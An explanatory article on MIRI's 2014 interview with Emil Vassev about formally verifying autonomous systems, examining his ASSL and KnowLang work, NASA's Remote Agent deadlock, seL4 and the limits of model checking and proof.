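# MIRI's 2014 interview with Emil Vassev on formally verifying autonomous systems

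## What was the interview, and what did Vassev say about safety?

Formal verification means showing, by proof or exhaustive search, that a model or program satisfies an exact description of what it must do. On 30 January 2014, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published an interview about how much this technique can add to the safety of autonomous machines. MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies how to get good outcomes from future advanced AI. Its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, interviewed Emil Vassev, then a research fellow at Lero, the Irish Software Engineering Research Centre at the University of Limerick. According to MIRI's *Emil Vassev on Formal Verification*, Vassev was leading Lero's joint project with the European Space Agency (ESA) on developing autonomous software, and he held a patent from work with NASA.

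MIRI began interviewing outside experts regularly in the summer of 2013 and published 16 interviews between July and December. MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014) gives the reasons. The staff wanted to test their assumptions on people who might disagree, and to build relationships with researchers who might one day contribute. Interviews also took only a few hours of staff time each, compared with 5 to 25 hours for a short analysis post and as many as 60 for a long one. MIRI planned four or more interviews a month for 2014.

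Several of these conversations dealt with software that must not fail. MIRI had already interviewed Kathleen Fisher, a program manager at the US defence research agency DARPA who worked on high-assurance systems. In March, Muehlhauser's *Research Updates* (2014) listed new interviews on safety-critical systems and on programs that are correct by construction. In May, MIRI published *Johann Schumann on high-assurance systems* (2014), an interview with a researcher at NASA Ames. MIRI published 54 expert interviews in 2014, nearly all of them begun in 2013 or early 2014. It lowered the series' priority midway through the year because of "apparent diminishing returns". MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) put technical research and recruiting ahead of this kind of work.

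### The basic terms

Suppose an aircraft has one door, which must not be open in flight. An engineer can crudely describe the aircraft by whether it is on the ground or in the air and whether the door is locked, unlocked or open, which gives six possible states. A formal specification describes, in a language with exact mathematical meaning, what a system must do. Here it could be a single line, □¬(air ∧ open), which reads "always (□), it is not the case (¬) that the aircraft is in the air and (∧) the door is open".

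This line is a safety property, a statement that something bad never happens. A liveness property states that something good eventually happens, for example that the door opens at some point after the crew ask for it on the ground. Engineers want both kinds because a door welded shut would satisfy the safety property but not the liveness property.

Model checking automatically searches all reachable states of a model to see whether a property holds. The search might start on the ground with the door locked and follow every step the design allows. If the design permits takeoff regardless of the door's state, the search soon reaches "in the air, open", and the engineer can see the steps that led there (unlock, open, take off). If takeoff requires a locked door and the lock releases only on the ground, the search reaches four states, none with the door open in the air, so the property holds.

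Deductive verification reaches the same result by logical proof from axioms, often with human guidance and a proof assistant, a program that checks each step. The engineer proves that "if the aircraft is in the air, the door is locked" is true at the start and that no permitted step can make it false. This shows that it is always true, without listing the states. This saves no work with six states, but real systems can have far too many to search.

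Vassev studies autonomic systems, which configure, repair, optimise and protect themselves under high-level goals. A spacecraft in deep space needs some of this ability because it must often operate without help from Earth. Vassev had worked on two languages for specifying such systems, ASSL and KnowLang.

### Two cultures

Muehlhauser opened with a line from *Swarm technology at NASA*, a magazine article on swarms of small spacecraft that Vassev had written with Sterritt and two others: "software developed using formal methods tends to be more reliable." The article presents this as a lesson from practice and gives no figures. Muehlhauser then described two "cultures" he had noticed among AI scientists. Some stress that formal methods can handle only limited systems, and they advise building a working system in the usual way and making it safe near the end. Others think that strong guarantees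 are generally possible only when people design a system for safety from the ground up. He said that most of the machine learning researchers he spoke to wanted to build first, while Fisher and others in safety-critical work wanted safety in the design. He asked Vassev for his view.

Vassev thought that each approach has its niche, depending on how important safety is to the system, but he said he leaned towards designing for safety. This was because he regarded AI as a control mechanism that can act only through the functions its system has. An AI can detect and respond to a hazard only if the machine has the means to do so. A machine whose designers planned for safety gives the AI more functions for handling hazards.

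The argument for designing safety in early seems right, but it gives little help in deciding whether that design should include proof, because a team could fit a machine with every sensor and backup it needs without writing a formal specification. In an earlier interview that MIRI quoted in its review, Greg Morrisett made a stronger claim about security, that re-architecting and re-coding "will almost always lead to a win" over protection that engineers add afterwards.

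Vassev also said that both cultures lean towards formal methods, which is odd because Muehlhauser had just described the build-first camp as dwelling on the limits of those methods. The mismatch probably comes from what Vassev means by AI. He says a machine shows AI when it can turn data into information relevant to its context, and that information into conclusions. To do this it needs "artificial awareness", meaning it must sense its own components and its surroundings, compare them with standards of performance, and recognise which states are normal. People have to transfer the knowledge this requires to the machine, so Vassev calls knowledge representation a formal specification of the AI system's "brain". If the machine is to learn, he adds, this brain needs an open-world model, which treats statements missing from the machine's knowledge as unknown rather than false.

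A neural network, by contrast, consists of a very large set of numbers, which a training program adjusts until the outputs fit the examples. In a "brain" of Vassev's kind, an engineer can look up the rule about dangerous radiation, read it, and try to prove something about it. Nobody writes down what a neural network knows, so there is no such rule to look up, and its mistakes mostly show up as error rates. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, name false positives and false negatives in classifying objects as known limitations of the machine learning that autonomous systems typically use to perceive their surroundings. So Vassev's confidence about verifying an AI applies to systems whose knowledge is already halfway to a specification. Extending it to trained networks would take a further argument.

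### From a hazard to a requirement

Vassev said that safety is an especially important source of requirements for many NASA and ESA systems, and that engineers typically derive the safety requirements for an AI in four stages. He gave no worked example, but one of his papers has the material for one. In *Autonomy requirements engineering*, Vassev and Hinchey (2013) studied what BepiColombo, a mission to Mercury then awaiting launch, would have to do autonomously. Their procedure starts from the mission's goals, but its results fit the four stages well enough.

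The first step is to identify hazards, which are any conditions that may lead to an accident. For a spacecraft so near the Sun, high solar irradiation is an obvious hazard.

In hazard analysis, engineers trace how a system could get from a safe state to an accident. For example, radiation could rise above what a spacecraft's electronics and instruments can tolerate. They would then degrade or fail, and the spacecraft might lose its ability to steer or do its science.

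The next step is to identify the safety capabilities, which are the functions the system needs to pursue its goals and stay safe. BepiColombo has to detect the radiation and store the level that each instrument can tolerate. It also needs ways to respond, such as shades, a power system that can switch equipment off, and engines that can move the spacecraft.

Requirements derivation turns all this into things the system must do. Vassev and Hinchey wrote two responses as self-* objectives, Vassev's term for goals that drive a system's adaptive behaviour in a given situation. One is to detect high irradiation and then shade or turn off the electronics and instruments. The other is to detect it and use chemical propulsion to "get away if possible" to a safe position around Mercury. They assigned both objectives to the composite craft, which carries the mission's two orbiters, and to the planetary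 orbiter for when it flies alone. The spacecraft can't stop the Sun's radiation, so each objective has to keep that radiation from causing damage. Terms like "high" and "if possible" need exact definitions before anyone can verify that the system meets these objectives.

All of this depends on the list of hazards from the first stage. BepiColombo ran into a different kind of hazard on 21 November 2026, when it fired its thrusters to enter orbit around Mercury. The burn should have lasted 37 minutes, but it stopped after 77% of the planned change in velocity and left the craft in a stable 75-hour orbit instead of a 58-hour one, as Emily B reported in *BepiColumbo Orbits Mercury Despite Curtailed Insertion Burn* (2026). The spacecraft had gone into safe mode, a protective state with reduced activity. Investigators traced the problem to a software glitch, according to ESA's *BepiColombo safely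 in Mercury orbit despite unexpected challenge*, and the two orbiters remained on track to separate on 9 December. Vassev and Hinchey's study was a proof of concept about requirements, so the glitch isn't evidence for or against their method. But an engineer who looked for hazards only in the environment would have missed this one, because it came from the software.

### "Up to 99%"

Muehlhauser took it as given that no system can be 100% safe, partly because its designers may miss a hazard or model it badly. He asked Vassev for an intuitive sense of how much formal methods add. As an illustration, he suggested that a space probe might have a 70% chance of completing its mission with lots of testing but no formal methods, and a 90% chance with both testing and formal verification.

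Vassev described three ways formal methods help. They expose safety flaws before implementation, so engineers can find the takeoff with an open door in the model, where it is easy to fix. They also improve the requirements, and therefore the design. (Anyone who tries to write the door rule exactly has to decide whether an aircraft speeding down the runway counts as "in the air".) And engineers can use a formal specification to generate efficient test cases, such as an attempt to open the door in each phase of flight.

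Vassev said that formal verification complements testing but does not replace it, since people can make errors both when they capture a safety requirement and when they implement it. He also said that formal methods "can only add on safety". That is true if the project does as much testing as it would have done anyway, but a team with a fixed budget has to take the hours from other work, which could include testing. Vassev and colleagues partly address this in the swarm article, where they say that formal methods cost more early in a project but less during coding, testing and maintenance, when correcting errors is far more expensive.

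Vassev's intuition was that the three benefits together may help engineers build a system with "up to 99% safety guarantee", though this depends on the system's complexity.

I̶t is hard to know what to do with this.

Muehlhauser had asked for the difference between two probabilities, but Vassev gave only an upper limit of 99% for one of them, the probability with formal methods. If testing alone would have given 98%, formal methods add at most one percentage point, and if it would have given 70%, they add up to 29. Vassev cited no projects or failure records. The swarm article even counts against his estimate, since he and his co-authors write there that current verification methods are not sufficient for adaptive systems such as the swarm, because the number of states is too large.

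Vassev also did not define a failure. The swarm article quotes a standard definition of software reliability as the probability of failure-free operation "for a specified period of time in a specified environment", but the 99% comes with neither a period nor an environment. BepiColombo's short burn on 21 November was a software failure if the measure is failure-free operation, but the software has not failed so far by Muehlhauser's measure, which is completing the mission.

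The missing time period makes an even bigger difference. If the failure rate λ is constant, a simplifying assumption, the chance of running for t hours without a failure is e^(−λt). Suppose that chance is 0.99. If the 99% refers to one hour of operation, λ is about 0.01, or one failure in a hundred hours. If it refers to an eight-year journey like BepiColombo's, roughly 70,000 hours, λ is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, or one failure in seven million hours, which is lower by a factor of 70,000.

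Aviation regulators set these terms in advance. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, classes a failure condition as catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the airplane. Each such condition should have an average probability on the order of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) or less per flight hour. Engineers calculate this average by predicting how often the condition will occur over the operating life of all airplanes of the type, then dividing by the total hours those airplanes will fly. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the one-in-a-billion figure comes from a limit of one accident in ten million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together, which engineers divide among an assumed 100 failure conditions.

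The limit for all systems together is the fairer comparison, since Vassev was also talking about a whole system. If his 99% is per hour, the implied failure rate is 100,000 times that limit. If it covers an eight-year mission, the rate is close to the limit. A probe's risk is concentrated in a few events such as launch and orbit insertion, so assuming a constant rate is crude, but correcting for that wouldn't close a gap this wide. Nothing in the interview shows which period he meant, so the figure could describe a dangerous machine or one nearly as reliable as an airliner.

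The FAA calls such numbers guidelines, and meeting them gives a design some of the evidence it needs but not necessarily enough. It also accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible. It uses "development assurance" to deal with mistakes in requirements, design and implementation. This is planned, systematic work to find and correct those mistakes, with more rigour where a malfunction would do more harm. Vassev's three benefits address the same mistakes, and his case for formal methods is more convincing as an account of how to do this work than as a percentage.

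## How do ASSL and KnowLang describe an autonomous system, and what was checked?

When Vassev speaks of self-* objectives, or of knowledge as the specification of a machine's "brain", he is drawing on years of work with two languages that the interview hardly mentions. The Autonomic System Specification Language (ASSL) is named once, in the title of a paper he recommends. KnowLang is never named, though MIRI's short biography mentions ASCENS, the European project on groups of adaptive machines for which Lero created it.

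That work involved four activities that are easy to confuse. Specifying means writing down exactly what a system should do. Generating means having a tool turn the specification into a program. Testing means running the program on some cases and observing what happens. Proving means showing that a property holds in every case. Vassev and his colleagues did a lot of specifying and generating, some testing, and almost no proving.

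### Tiers, fluents and mappings

ASSL describes a system in three tiers. The top tier covers the whole autonomic system, including its objectives, its general policies and the list of its parts. The middle tier, the interaction protocol, defines the messages the parts may exchange and the channels that carry them. The lowest tier describes each autonomic element, a self-managing unit such as a single spacecraft, with its own policies, actions and measurements. Engineers can leave out much of this, but every specification needs at least one self-management policy.

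A policy consists of fluents and mappings. A fluent is a situation that one event starts and another ends, and a mapping ties the fluent to an action. Vassev and Hinchey (2021) give an example in *Prototyping Self-Healing Behavior for NASA Swarm-Based Systems with ASSL*. The loss of a spacecraft starts a fluent called inLosingSpacecraft, a mapping ties this fluent to the action notifyEarth, and the event earthNotified ends the fluent. The same fluent always leads to the same action. Engineers can also give an action a guard, which is a condition that must hold before the action runs.

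### A self-healing policy for ANTS

The Autonomous Nano-Technology Swarm (ANTS) is a NASA concept for exploring the asteroid belt with very small spacecraft that have solar sails. Up to 80% of them would be workers, each carrying an instrument such as a magnetometer. Rulers would coordinate the workers, and messengers would relay communications. The swarm would have little contact with Earth, so it would need to cope with losses on its own.

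In Vassev and Hinchey's scenario, each worker regularly sends its ruler a heartbeat, a short message that reads "alive". After a collision, the worker checks its instrument and reports any damage. The ruler can therefore detect a loss from either a damage report or a missing heartbeat. If too few workers remain, the ruler requests a replacement from another ruler, and if none is available, it may contact Earth.

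The specification expresses most of this in the following fluents:

| Where | What starts the fluent | Action | What ends the fluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | One minute passes | Send a heartbeat | The message goes out |
| Worker | The nearest object is less than 1 metre away | Check the instrument | The check finishes |
| Worker | The check finds the instrument broken | Send a damage report to the ruler | The message goes out |
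| Ruler | 90 seconds pass | Look for a heartbeat | A heartbeat arrives, or the worker counts as lost |
| Ruler | A heartbeat arrives | Look for a damage report | The instrument counts as working or lost |
| Ruler | An instrument counts as lost | Reconfigure the team | Reconfiguration succeeds or fails |
| Whole swarm | A spacecraft counts as lost | Send a message to Earth | The message goes out |

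Under these exact definitions, some words mean less than they seem to. A worker drifting past a rock at a distance of 90 centimetres counts as a "collision". The event earthNotified occurs when the message leaves the swarm, whether or not anyone on Earth receives it. A proof that the swarm always notifies Earth of a lost spacecraft would therefore show only that it always sends the message.

The specification leaves out the replacement. It doesn't count the workers or contain a request to another ruler. Its reconfigureTeam action contains no steps, only a guard and the events that signal success or failure.

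### Generating and testing the program

The toolset turned 293 lines of ASSL into 8,159 lines of Java, including comments, in 93 files. Vassev and Hinchey cite this ratio, about 28 to 1, as a sign that the specification is easier to understand than the program. That seems fair, although some of the Java is presumably standard code that any generated system would contain.

The program is a skeleton that runs, but some of its methods are empty, and engineers would have to write the code that connects it to real hardware. Vassev and Hinchey tested it without adding anything by hand. They ran three versions of a "swarm" of one worker and one ruler.

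The original version operated normally. The worker sent a heartbeat after 60 seconds, the ruler received it at 90 seconds and found no damage report, and the cycle repeated.

For the next test, they added a simulated collision at 75 seconds and made the instrument check report a failure. The worker sent its damage report and the ruler started to reconfigure the team. The log then recorded the reconfiguration as done, but the action had no steps, so this means only that the program reached the end of it. The ruler also logged the instrument as working after the worker had sent the damage report, and corrected this a few entries later. Vassev and Hinchey explain that the ruler's check relied on a heartbeat from before the collision.

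In the last version, the collision came at 45 seconds, before the first heartbeat, and guards stopped the worker from checking its instrument or sending anything. When the ruler found no heartbeat at 90 seconds, the worker counted as lost and the program sent the message for Earth.

Vassev and Hinchey call the tests "strong evidence" of valid self-management. The logs match the policy in all three runs, which is decent evidence that the generator translated the policy correctly but much weaker evidence that the policy would keep a swarm operating.

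The heartbeats show why. The worker sends one every 60 seconds, but the ruler looks for one only every 90. If the channel queues unread messages and the ruler takes one at a time, the backlog grows by one message every three minutes, or 480 in a day. If the worker were destroyed after a day, the ruler would keep receiving old "alive" messages for another 12 hours. If the channel keeps only the latest message, no backlog forms. The published log of the first test covers about three minutes, which is too short to tell which way the channel works. Even a proof of the liveness property "the ruler eventually detects a lost worker" wouldn't rule out the delay, because detection after 12 hours would still satisfy that property. An engineer would have to specify a time limit.

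Vassev and Hinchey acknowledge other gaps. The model has no checks of a worker's navigation, communications or computer, and an instrument counts as working even if its performance has degraded. The swarm also can't recover from mistakes such as drifting out of position. The tests may be much older than the 2021 paper, since they used Java 1.6, which was released in 2006.

### What the ASSL tools could verify

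ASSL had one working verification tool, a consistency checker. It searches a whole specification for mismatched types and ambiguous definitions, and applies a fixed set of rules, one of which requires every system to have a self-management policy. In *Developing Model-Checking Mechanisms for ASSL*, Vassev and Hinchey (2010) disabled the entire policy section of a specification, and the checker reported an error.

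A specification can pass all these checks and still be badly wrong. If an engineer set the collision threshold, which is in kilometres, to 1 instead of 0.001, a worker would register a collision with anything less than a kilometre away. The type would still be correct and the policy still present. In *Developing Experimental Models for NASA Missions with ASSL* (2010), Vassev and Hinchey acknowledge that the checker can't handle logical errors. It therefore can't establish liveness properties or safety properties, such as freedom from deadlock, in which parts of a program wait for each other forever.

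Vassev and Hinchey were developing a model checker to fill this gap, which would turn a specification into a graph of the system's reachable states and search it. In 2010 they had program structures for building the graph but were still deciding whether to write their own search engine or adopt an existing one such as SPIN. They also planned to translate specifications for GEAR, an outside model checker, and to check the generated Java with Java PathFinder. Of these four mechanisms, only the consistency checker was fully implemented.

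Size would have limited both ways of checking. Java PathFinder could effectively check programs of up to about 10,000 lines, and the skeleton for one worker and one ruler would barely have fit within that limit. The graph for the built-in model checker would grow exponentially with the number of parts running at once. Vassev and Hinchey considered shrinking it by merging detailed states or ignoring improbable ones, but ignoring states would make the result only probabilistic.

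The model checker was still under development in September 2013, four months before the interview, according to Vassev and Hinchey's slides for a NASA workshop, *Modeling the Image-Processing Behavior of the NASA Voyager Mission with ASSL* (2013). Their 2021 paper reports consistency checking and test runs for the ANTS model, but no model checking.

Vassev and Hinchey make a stronger claim about the generated code. They write that ASSL guarantees the code is consistent with the specification because the toolset produces it automatically. This holds only if the generator has no bugs, which test runs can support but not prove. The guarantee also doesn't cover errors in the specification, which the generator will reproduce in the program.

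*Automated test case generation of self-managing policies* (Vassev, Hinchey and Nixon, 2010), which Vassev recommends in the interview, describes another planned tool. It would take a set of policies and generate tests that each follow a single path through a policy. Where necessary, it would replace parts of the specification to force the program down that path. Vassev and Hinchey did much the same by hand when they added a collision to the ANTS model.

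The generator was under development in 2010, and in the MIRI interview Vassev still described automatic test generation as one of the techniques that were "not that well-developed". This weakens the benefit of deriving efficient test cases from formal specifications, one of the three behind his 99% figure. The idea is sound, but his own work gave him little experience of how much safety it adds.

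### A liveness property for Voyager

A model of NASA's Voyager 2 probe, launched in 1977, most clearly shows what a proof in ASSL might look like. The probe photographed planets and their moons, applied colour filters and sent the images to Earth as streams of pixels. Vassev and Hinchey modelled the probe and the antennas on Earth as autonomic elements that exchange messages. Their specification was more than 1,000 lines long.

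Vassev and Hinchey wanted to check that whenever the probe takes a picture, it eventually sends a message to the antennas. They traced this through seven states. Taking the picture triggers an event, which starts a fluent. The event ends, the fluent leads to a processing action, the action calls a communication function, and the function sends the message. General rules justify the important steps. For example, one rule states that a function eventually starts once an action has started.

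This example illustrates the method reasonably well, but it was an easy case. The search engine didn't exist yet, so they derived the graph analytically, and they simplified it for clarity. Each state except the last leads to exactly one other state, so the probe is bound to send the message. A real check would have to include events that could change the path, such as a transmitter failure or a second picture arriving while the probe is still processing the first.

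Vassev and Hinchey also generated a working prototype, and its behaviour "strictly followed" the policy. The prototype was purely a Java program, with the spacecraft and antennas as software components. It left out most of the spacecraft's parts and added no autonomy beyond what the real Voyager already had. They planned to add the radio, the cameras and self-healing later.

### Choosing between actions in KnowLang

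An ASSL policy gives a fixed response to each situation. KnowLang is for systems that have several possible responses and need to learn which works best.

Many developers preferred to build knowledge into ordinary program code, because a system that looks up facts and reasons about them while it runs can be slow. Vassev, Hinchey and Gaudin reply in *Knowledge Representation for Self-Adaptive Behavior* (2012) that this works for a fixed set of tasks, but that AI has to deal with tasks nobody can fully list in advance.

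A KnowLang specification describes the concepts and objects in the system's world, how they relate, and the facts, rules and constraints that apply. The system can query this knowledge, update it and draw new conclusions from it. A situation consists of a state, the actions that led to it and the actions possible from it, sometimes with a history of events. A policy has a goal, which is a change from one state to another, and a set of conditions that determine which actions to take. Probabilities link situations to policies and express how strongly the system should believe that a given situation calls for a given policy.

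Vassev and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that carries items from point A to point B by one of two routes. At first, the belief for taking route one is 0.9 and for route two 0.1, because route one is shorter. When the robot finds route one blocked, it returns to A and takes route two, and the beliefs shift to 0.8 and 0.2. If route one keeps being blocked, the beliefs eventually reach 0.4 and 0.6, and the robot starts taking route two first.

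Vassev and colleagues report no verification of this model, but some of its properties could be proved. While the beliefs are 0.9 and 0.1, an engineer could prove that a loaded robot at A always tries route one first. The example gives no exact rule for updating the beliefs, but with one, an engineer could also prove how the robot's choices change as it learns. For example, if each failure moved 0.1 from route one to route two and route one stayed blocked, the robot would switch after five failures.

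The robot can reach B only if at least one route is open. That is a fact about the building, so a proof that the robot gets there has to assume it. A proof also can't show that 0.9 was a sensible initial belief. KnowLang lets a running system change which situations trigger a policy, so a proof about the robot's original policies might not apply to the ones it has a year later.

### From models to flight

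Lero's work with ESA used Autonomy Requirements Engineering to produce the BepiColombo objectives. This method comes before all of this, because someone still has to write its objectives in a formal language before a tool can check them.

None of this work is reported to have reached flight software. The BepiColombo study stopped at requirements, the robot's two routes were a hypothetical example, and the Voyager prototype simulated a probe that had left Earth decades earlier. ANTS was only a concept. In 2021, Vassev and Hinchey still planned to complete the generated skeleton and arrive at "the first experimental prototype of ANTS".

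## Where does proof about an autonomous system run out?

Even a finished model checker for ASSL would have had difficulty verifying a swarm like ANTS, because the number of states grows exponentially. In the MIRI interview, Vassev called this state explosion the main issue with model checking. He thought the technique was powerful only for "finite, yet small state spaces".

### State explosion and the price of abstraction

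Suppose a swarm has one ruler and nine workers, and each craft can be in any of eight states. The swarm then has 8¹⁰, or 1,073,741,824, joint states. A checker that handled a million states a second would take about 18 minutes to check them all. With fifteen craft, it would take more than a year.

Vassev's preferred answer was abstraction, which merges detailed states. If the model records only whether each craft is working or lost, the billion states shrink to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If it records only how many craft are working, there are only 11 states, from zero to ten. But then "nine working" could describe a swarm that has lost one worker or its only ruler. This model can't express the property that a worker always takes over from a lost ruler, so an engineer can't use it to prove that property.

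Recording the ruler separately and counting only the workers fixes this and gives 2 × 10 = 20 states. Vassev warned that a coarse model may no longer represent the system adequately, and this example suggests that whether a model is adequate depends on the property being proved. The 11-state model is adequate for proving that the swarm never drops below five working craft.

The coarse model must also allow every step that the real system can take, so that a safety property proved for the model holds for the system too. If the engineer has left out a step, the proof may not cover an accident that begins with it.

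### Remote Agent

NASA flew an autonomous controller in space after model checking part of it. According to NASA's *Remote Agent Experiment Validation*, Remote Agent was reusable AI software that let people command a spacecraft by setting goals and could recover from faults. It flew on the probe Deep Space 1 in May 1999. Two years earlier, a NASA group had used the model checker SPIN on the core of Remote Agent's Executive, the subsystem that carries out plans, as Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*.

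The group spent about 12 person-weeks reducing about 3,000 lines of Lisp to a 500-line model with only a few tasks. The searches typically covered 3,000 to 200,000 states and took 20 seconds or less.

They checked two properties. The first was that every task releases its locks before it ends. A lock reserves some condition, such as a camera being on, for that task. The second was that whenever a condition breaks, the program eventually informs the tasks that depend on it. This is written □(broken → ◇informed), where ◇ means "eventually".

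The second property is a liveness property. Engineers routinely write such properties in temporal logic, and although this one sets no deadline, its requirement is as exact as the rule about the aircraft door. Vassev therefore made a slip when he gave liveness as an example of uncertainty that is hard to formalise. He may have been thinking of "soft goals", which he mentions in the same answer. A system can satisfy these partly, and they are harder to define exactly.

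Using SPIN, the group found four timing errors and one harmless inefficiency. In one error, a monitoring routine checks for new events and goes to sleep if it finds none, so it can miss an event that arrives between the check and the sleep. The group suggested making the two a single step that nothing can interrupt.

Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on the morning of Monday 17 May 1999. By seven the next morning, the team saw that it had failed to carry out a command. Two tasks in the Executive were each waiting for an event that only the other could produce. The cause was the same pattern in another part of the Executive, where an event arrived between a check and a wait. Remote Agent had met 70% of its objectives by then, and met the rest in a six-hour run on Friday.

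More than 300 hours of system-level testing had not revealed the deadlock. Muscettola, a member of the team, told journalist John McHale that they had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing it. The NASA group then tried to find the fault over a weekend without knowing where it was. Some picked out about 700 suspicious lines by eye, helped by the resemblance to the 1997 error. Others modelled that code in Java, and the checker Java PathFinder reported the deadlock.

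This is good evidence that model checking can find rare timing errors that testing misses. It also suggests that state explosion is only part of the problem. The fault reached space because nobody had model checked that code, which programmers wrote after the 1997 study ended. The study was a trial of the technology, and the group lacked the resources to check the whole Executive. Even for the code they checked, they made most of their abstractions informally, so finding no errors would not have proved the Lisp program correct.

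### When the search for a proof never ends

Deductive verification avoids listing states, but Vassev said that it can give guarantees "only for simple safety properties" because a complete proof often never terminates. His reason was that first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not", is semi-decidable. A program can find a proof of any valid statement, one that is true under every interpretation, by trying every possible proof in order of length, but the search may run forever if the statement is invalid. A long search that has found no proof therefore doesn't show that the statement is invalid.

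For example, suppose every waypoint on a route has a later one, and if B is later than A and C is later than B, then C is later than A. On a finite route, some waypoint must then be later than itself, because the route has to loop back. But this doesn't follow for every route, since no waypoint is later than itself on the endless route 1, 2, 3 and so on. A program that tries every proof will therefore never find one that some waypoint must be later than itself, and a program that tests finite routes will never find a counterexample, although a person can see in a minute that the conclusion doesn't follow.

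Vassev's own example is harder to follow. He said that the proof of a car's speed rule might fail because some of the premises "may eventually lead to resolution refutation". Resolution proves a statement by assuming its opposite and deriving a contradiction, so a refutation is normally how a proof succeeds. In classical logic, adding premises also can't invalidate a conclusion. The proof can go wrong, though, if the rules contradict each other. Suppose one rule requires at most 20 mph near a school and another requires at least 40 mph on a main road. The two conflict when the school is on a main road, and any statement can then be proved from them, including that the car is safe.

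Semi-decidability limits a program that has to settle every statement by itself. It matters much less when a person works out the proof and a program checks each step, because checking a finished proof always ends. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) used this method in *seL4* to verify an operating-system kernel, the core program that has unrestricted access to a computer's hardware. They proved that its 8,700 lines of C always follow a specification that covers the kernel's response to every request, which is a much stronger result than proving a simple safety property.

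The proof took about 20 person-years, of which 11 went into the seL4 kernel itself and the rest into general tools and methods. It is 200,000 lines long and includes more than 150 invariants, statements that stay true whatever the kernel does. Testing and early use had found 16 defects in the C code, and the verification found another 144.

The seL4 project reports no functional-correctness defects in the verified code since 2009. It has found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the boot code, and in assumptions about hardware and compilers. Extending the proofs is still slow. Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on them, completed a proof in June for a version that lets critical and less critical tasks share a processor. In August it completed a proof that, on 64-bit Arm chips, the kernel stops applications from learning information without permission.

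Vassev's remark makes more sense as a point about simple systems. The seL4 team kept the kernel small, ran it on one processor and disabled interrupts most of the time. One new feature added less than 5% to the code but took about a person-year to re-verify. This suggests that proofs would be hard to maintain for a machine that changes its own policies while it runs, as KnowLang allows.

Abstraction can reduce the effort a proof takes. Gerwin Klein, who led the project, told Muehlhauser that proving integrity, meaning that applications can't change data without permission, took a twentieth of the effort of the original proof. The team had already proved that the C code matched its much simpler specification, so they could reason about the specification alone.

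AI has since reduced the work of proof much further. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan and Kan (2026) had an AI agent prove all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a logic for programs whose tasks run at the same time and share memory. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) reported about 6.5 million lines of machine-checked proof for the security of the messaging protocol Signal, down to the machine code. Vassev had hoped for fully automated proof "based on decidable logics", but this automation uses an undecidable logic, in which the AI suggests a proof and a small, trusted program accepts or rejects it.

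People still have to specify correctly what is to be proved. The Signal proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions that are assumed to be correct. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the AI model Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks. The proofs show that the programs won't crash at 239 entry points on inputs under 64 MB, in a model of one kind of processor and of Linux. A program that meets these conditions could still return wrong answers.

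### The school that the car doesn't see

Muehlhauser asked what engineers could prove about a self-driving car to make people more confident that it would never injure a pedestrian. Vassev suggested identifying critical situations and formalising a response to each, such as slowing to 20 mph near children or a school.

An engineer could plausibly prove that, if the brakes work as modelled, the controller slows the car to 20 mph in time whenever the software detects a school. That proof wouldn't cover a school the software fails to detect, where the car still needs to slow down to keep children safe.

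Suppose, for illustration, that the car detects 99.9% of schools and that each approach is independent of the others. The chance that it misses none in 1,000 approaches is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. For a 99% chance of no miss in those 1,000 approaches, it could overlook only about one school in 100,000. The 37% figure also depends on independence. If a tree hides one school in every thousand, and each car passes the same school every day, the average detection rate is still 99.9%, but all the misses come from the few cars whose school is hidden, and those cars miss it every day.

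*Self-Adaptive Software Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime* (Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues, 2012) separates these matters with the formula S, D ⊨ R. If the machine meets its specification S and the assumptions D about its surroundings hold, the requirement R holds. For the car, S is the speed rule and D includes the detection rate. If D is false, the software will probably fail to meet R, even if the proof is correct.

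One of their examples is a medical system that analyses patients' data and sends an alarm if necessary. The chance that an analysis leads to a failed alarm must be at most 0.5%. In their model, 12% of successful analyses call for an alarm, 4% of alarms fail, and 0.15% of analyses fail. The chance of a failed alarm is therefore 0.9985 × 0.12 × 0.04, or about 0.48%, so the system passes. If the alarm's failure rate rose to 4.2%, that chance would be just over 0.5% and the system would fail.

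Vassev said that probabilistic guarantees give less confidence than deductive ones but can handle more complex properties. The medical example complicates this, because the 0.48% figure follows with certainty from the model, and the doubt is about the failure rates put into it. Speaking to Muehlhauser, Klein drew a similar distinction between reasoning about probabilities inside a proof and judging how likely a proved system is to work.

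Calinescu and colleagues suggest that running software should keep updating its estimates of such rates and repeating the verification. The medical system could then switch to a more reliable alarm service. This works when the software can observe its failures, as it can with a failed alarm, but a car that drives past a hidden school usually can't detect that it missed one.

### Splitting the problem up

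For larger systems, Vassev recommended compositional verification, in which engineers verify parts or properties separately and then combine the results. Checking ten craft one at a time means searching 80 states (10 × 8) instead of a billion. Engineers could prove some properties deductively and others probabilistically, then combine these proofs using global invariants, which must hold for the whole system. Vassev listed four kinds of invariant, concerning goals, behaviour, interactions and resources.

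The invariants are needed because parts that are each correct can still fail when combined. Suppose a swarm's relay can handle four messages at once. Even if each craft is proven to send only one at a time, ten craft could send ten at once. A resource invariant would limit the total to four, and someone would have to prove that the craft coordinate well enough to stay within that limit. Interactions can be even harder to verify. In Remote Agent, each of the deadlocked tasks was waiting for a signal from the other and would have continued if it had received one.

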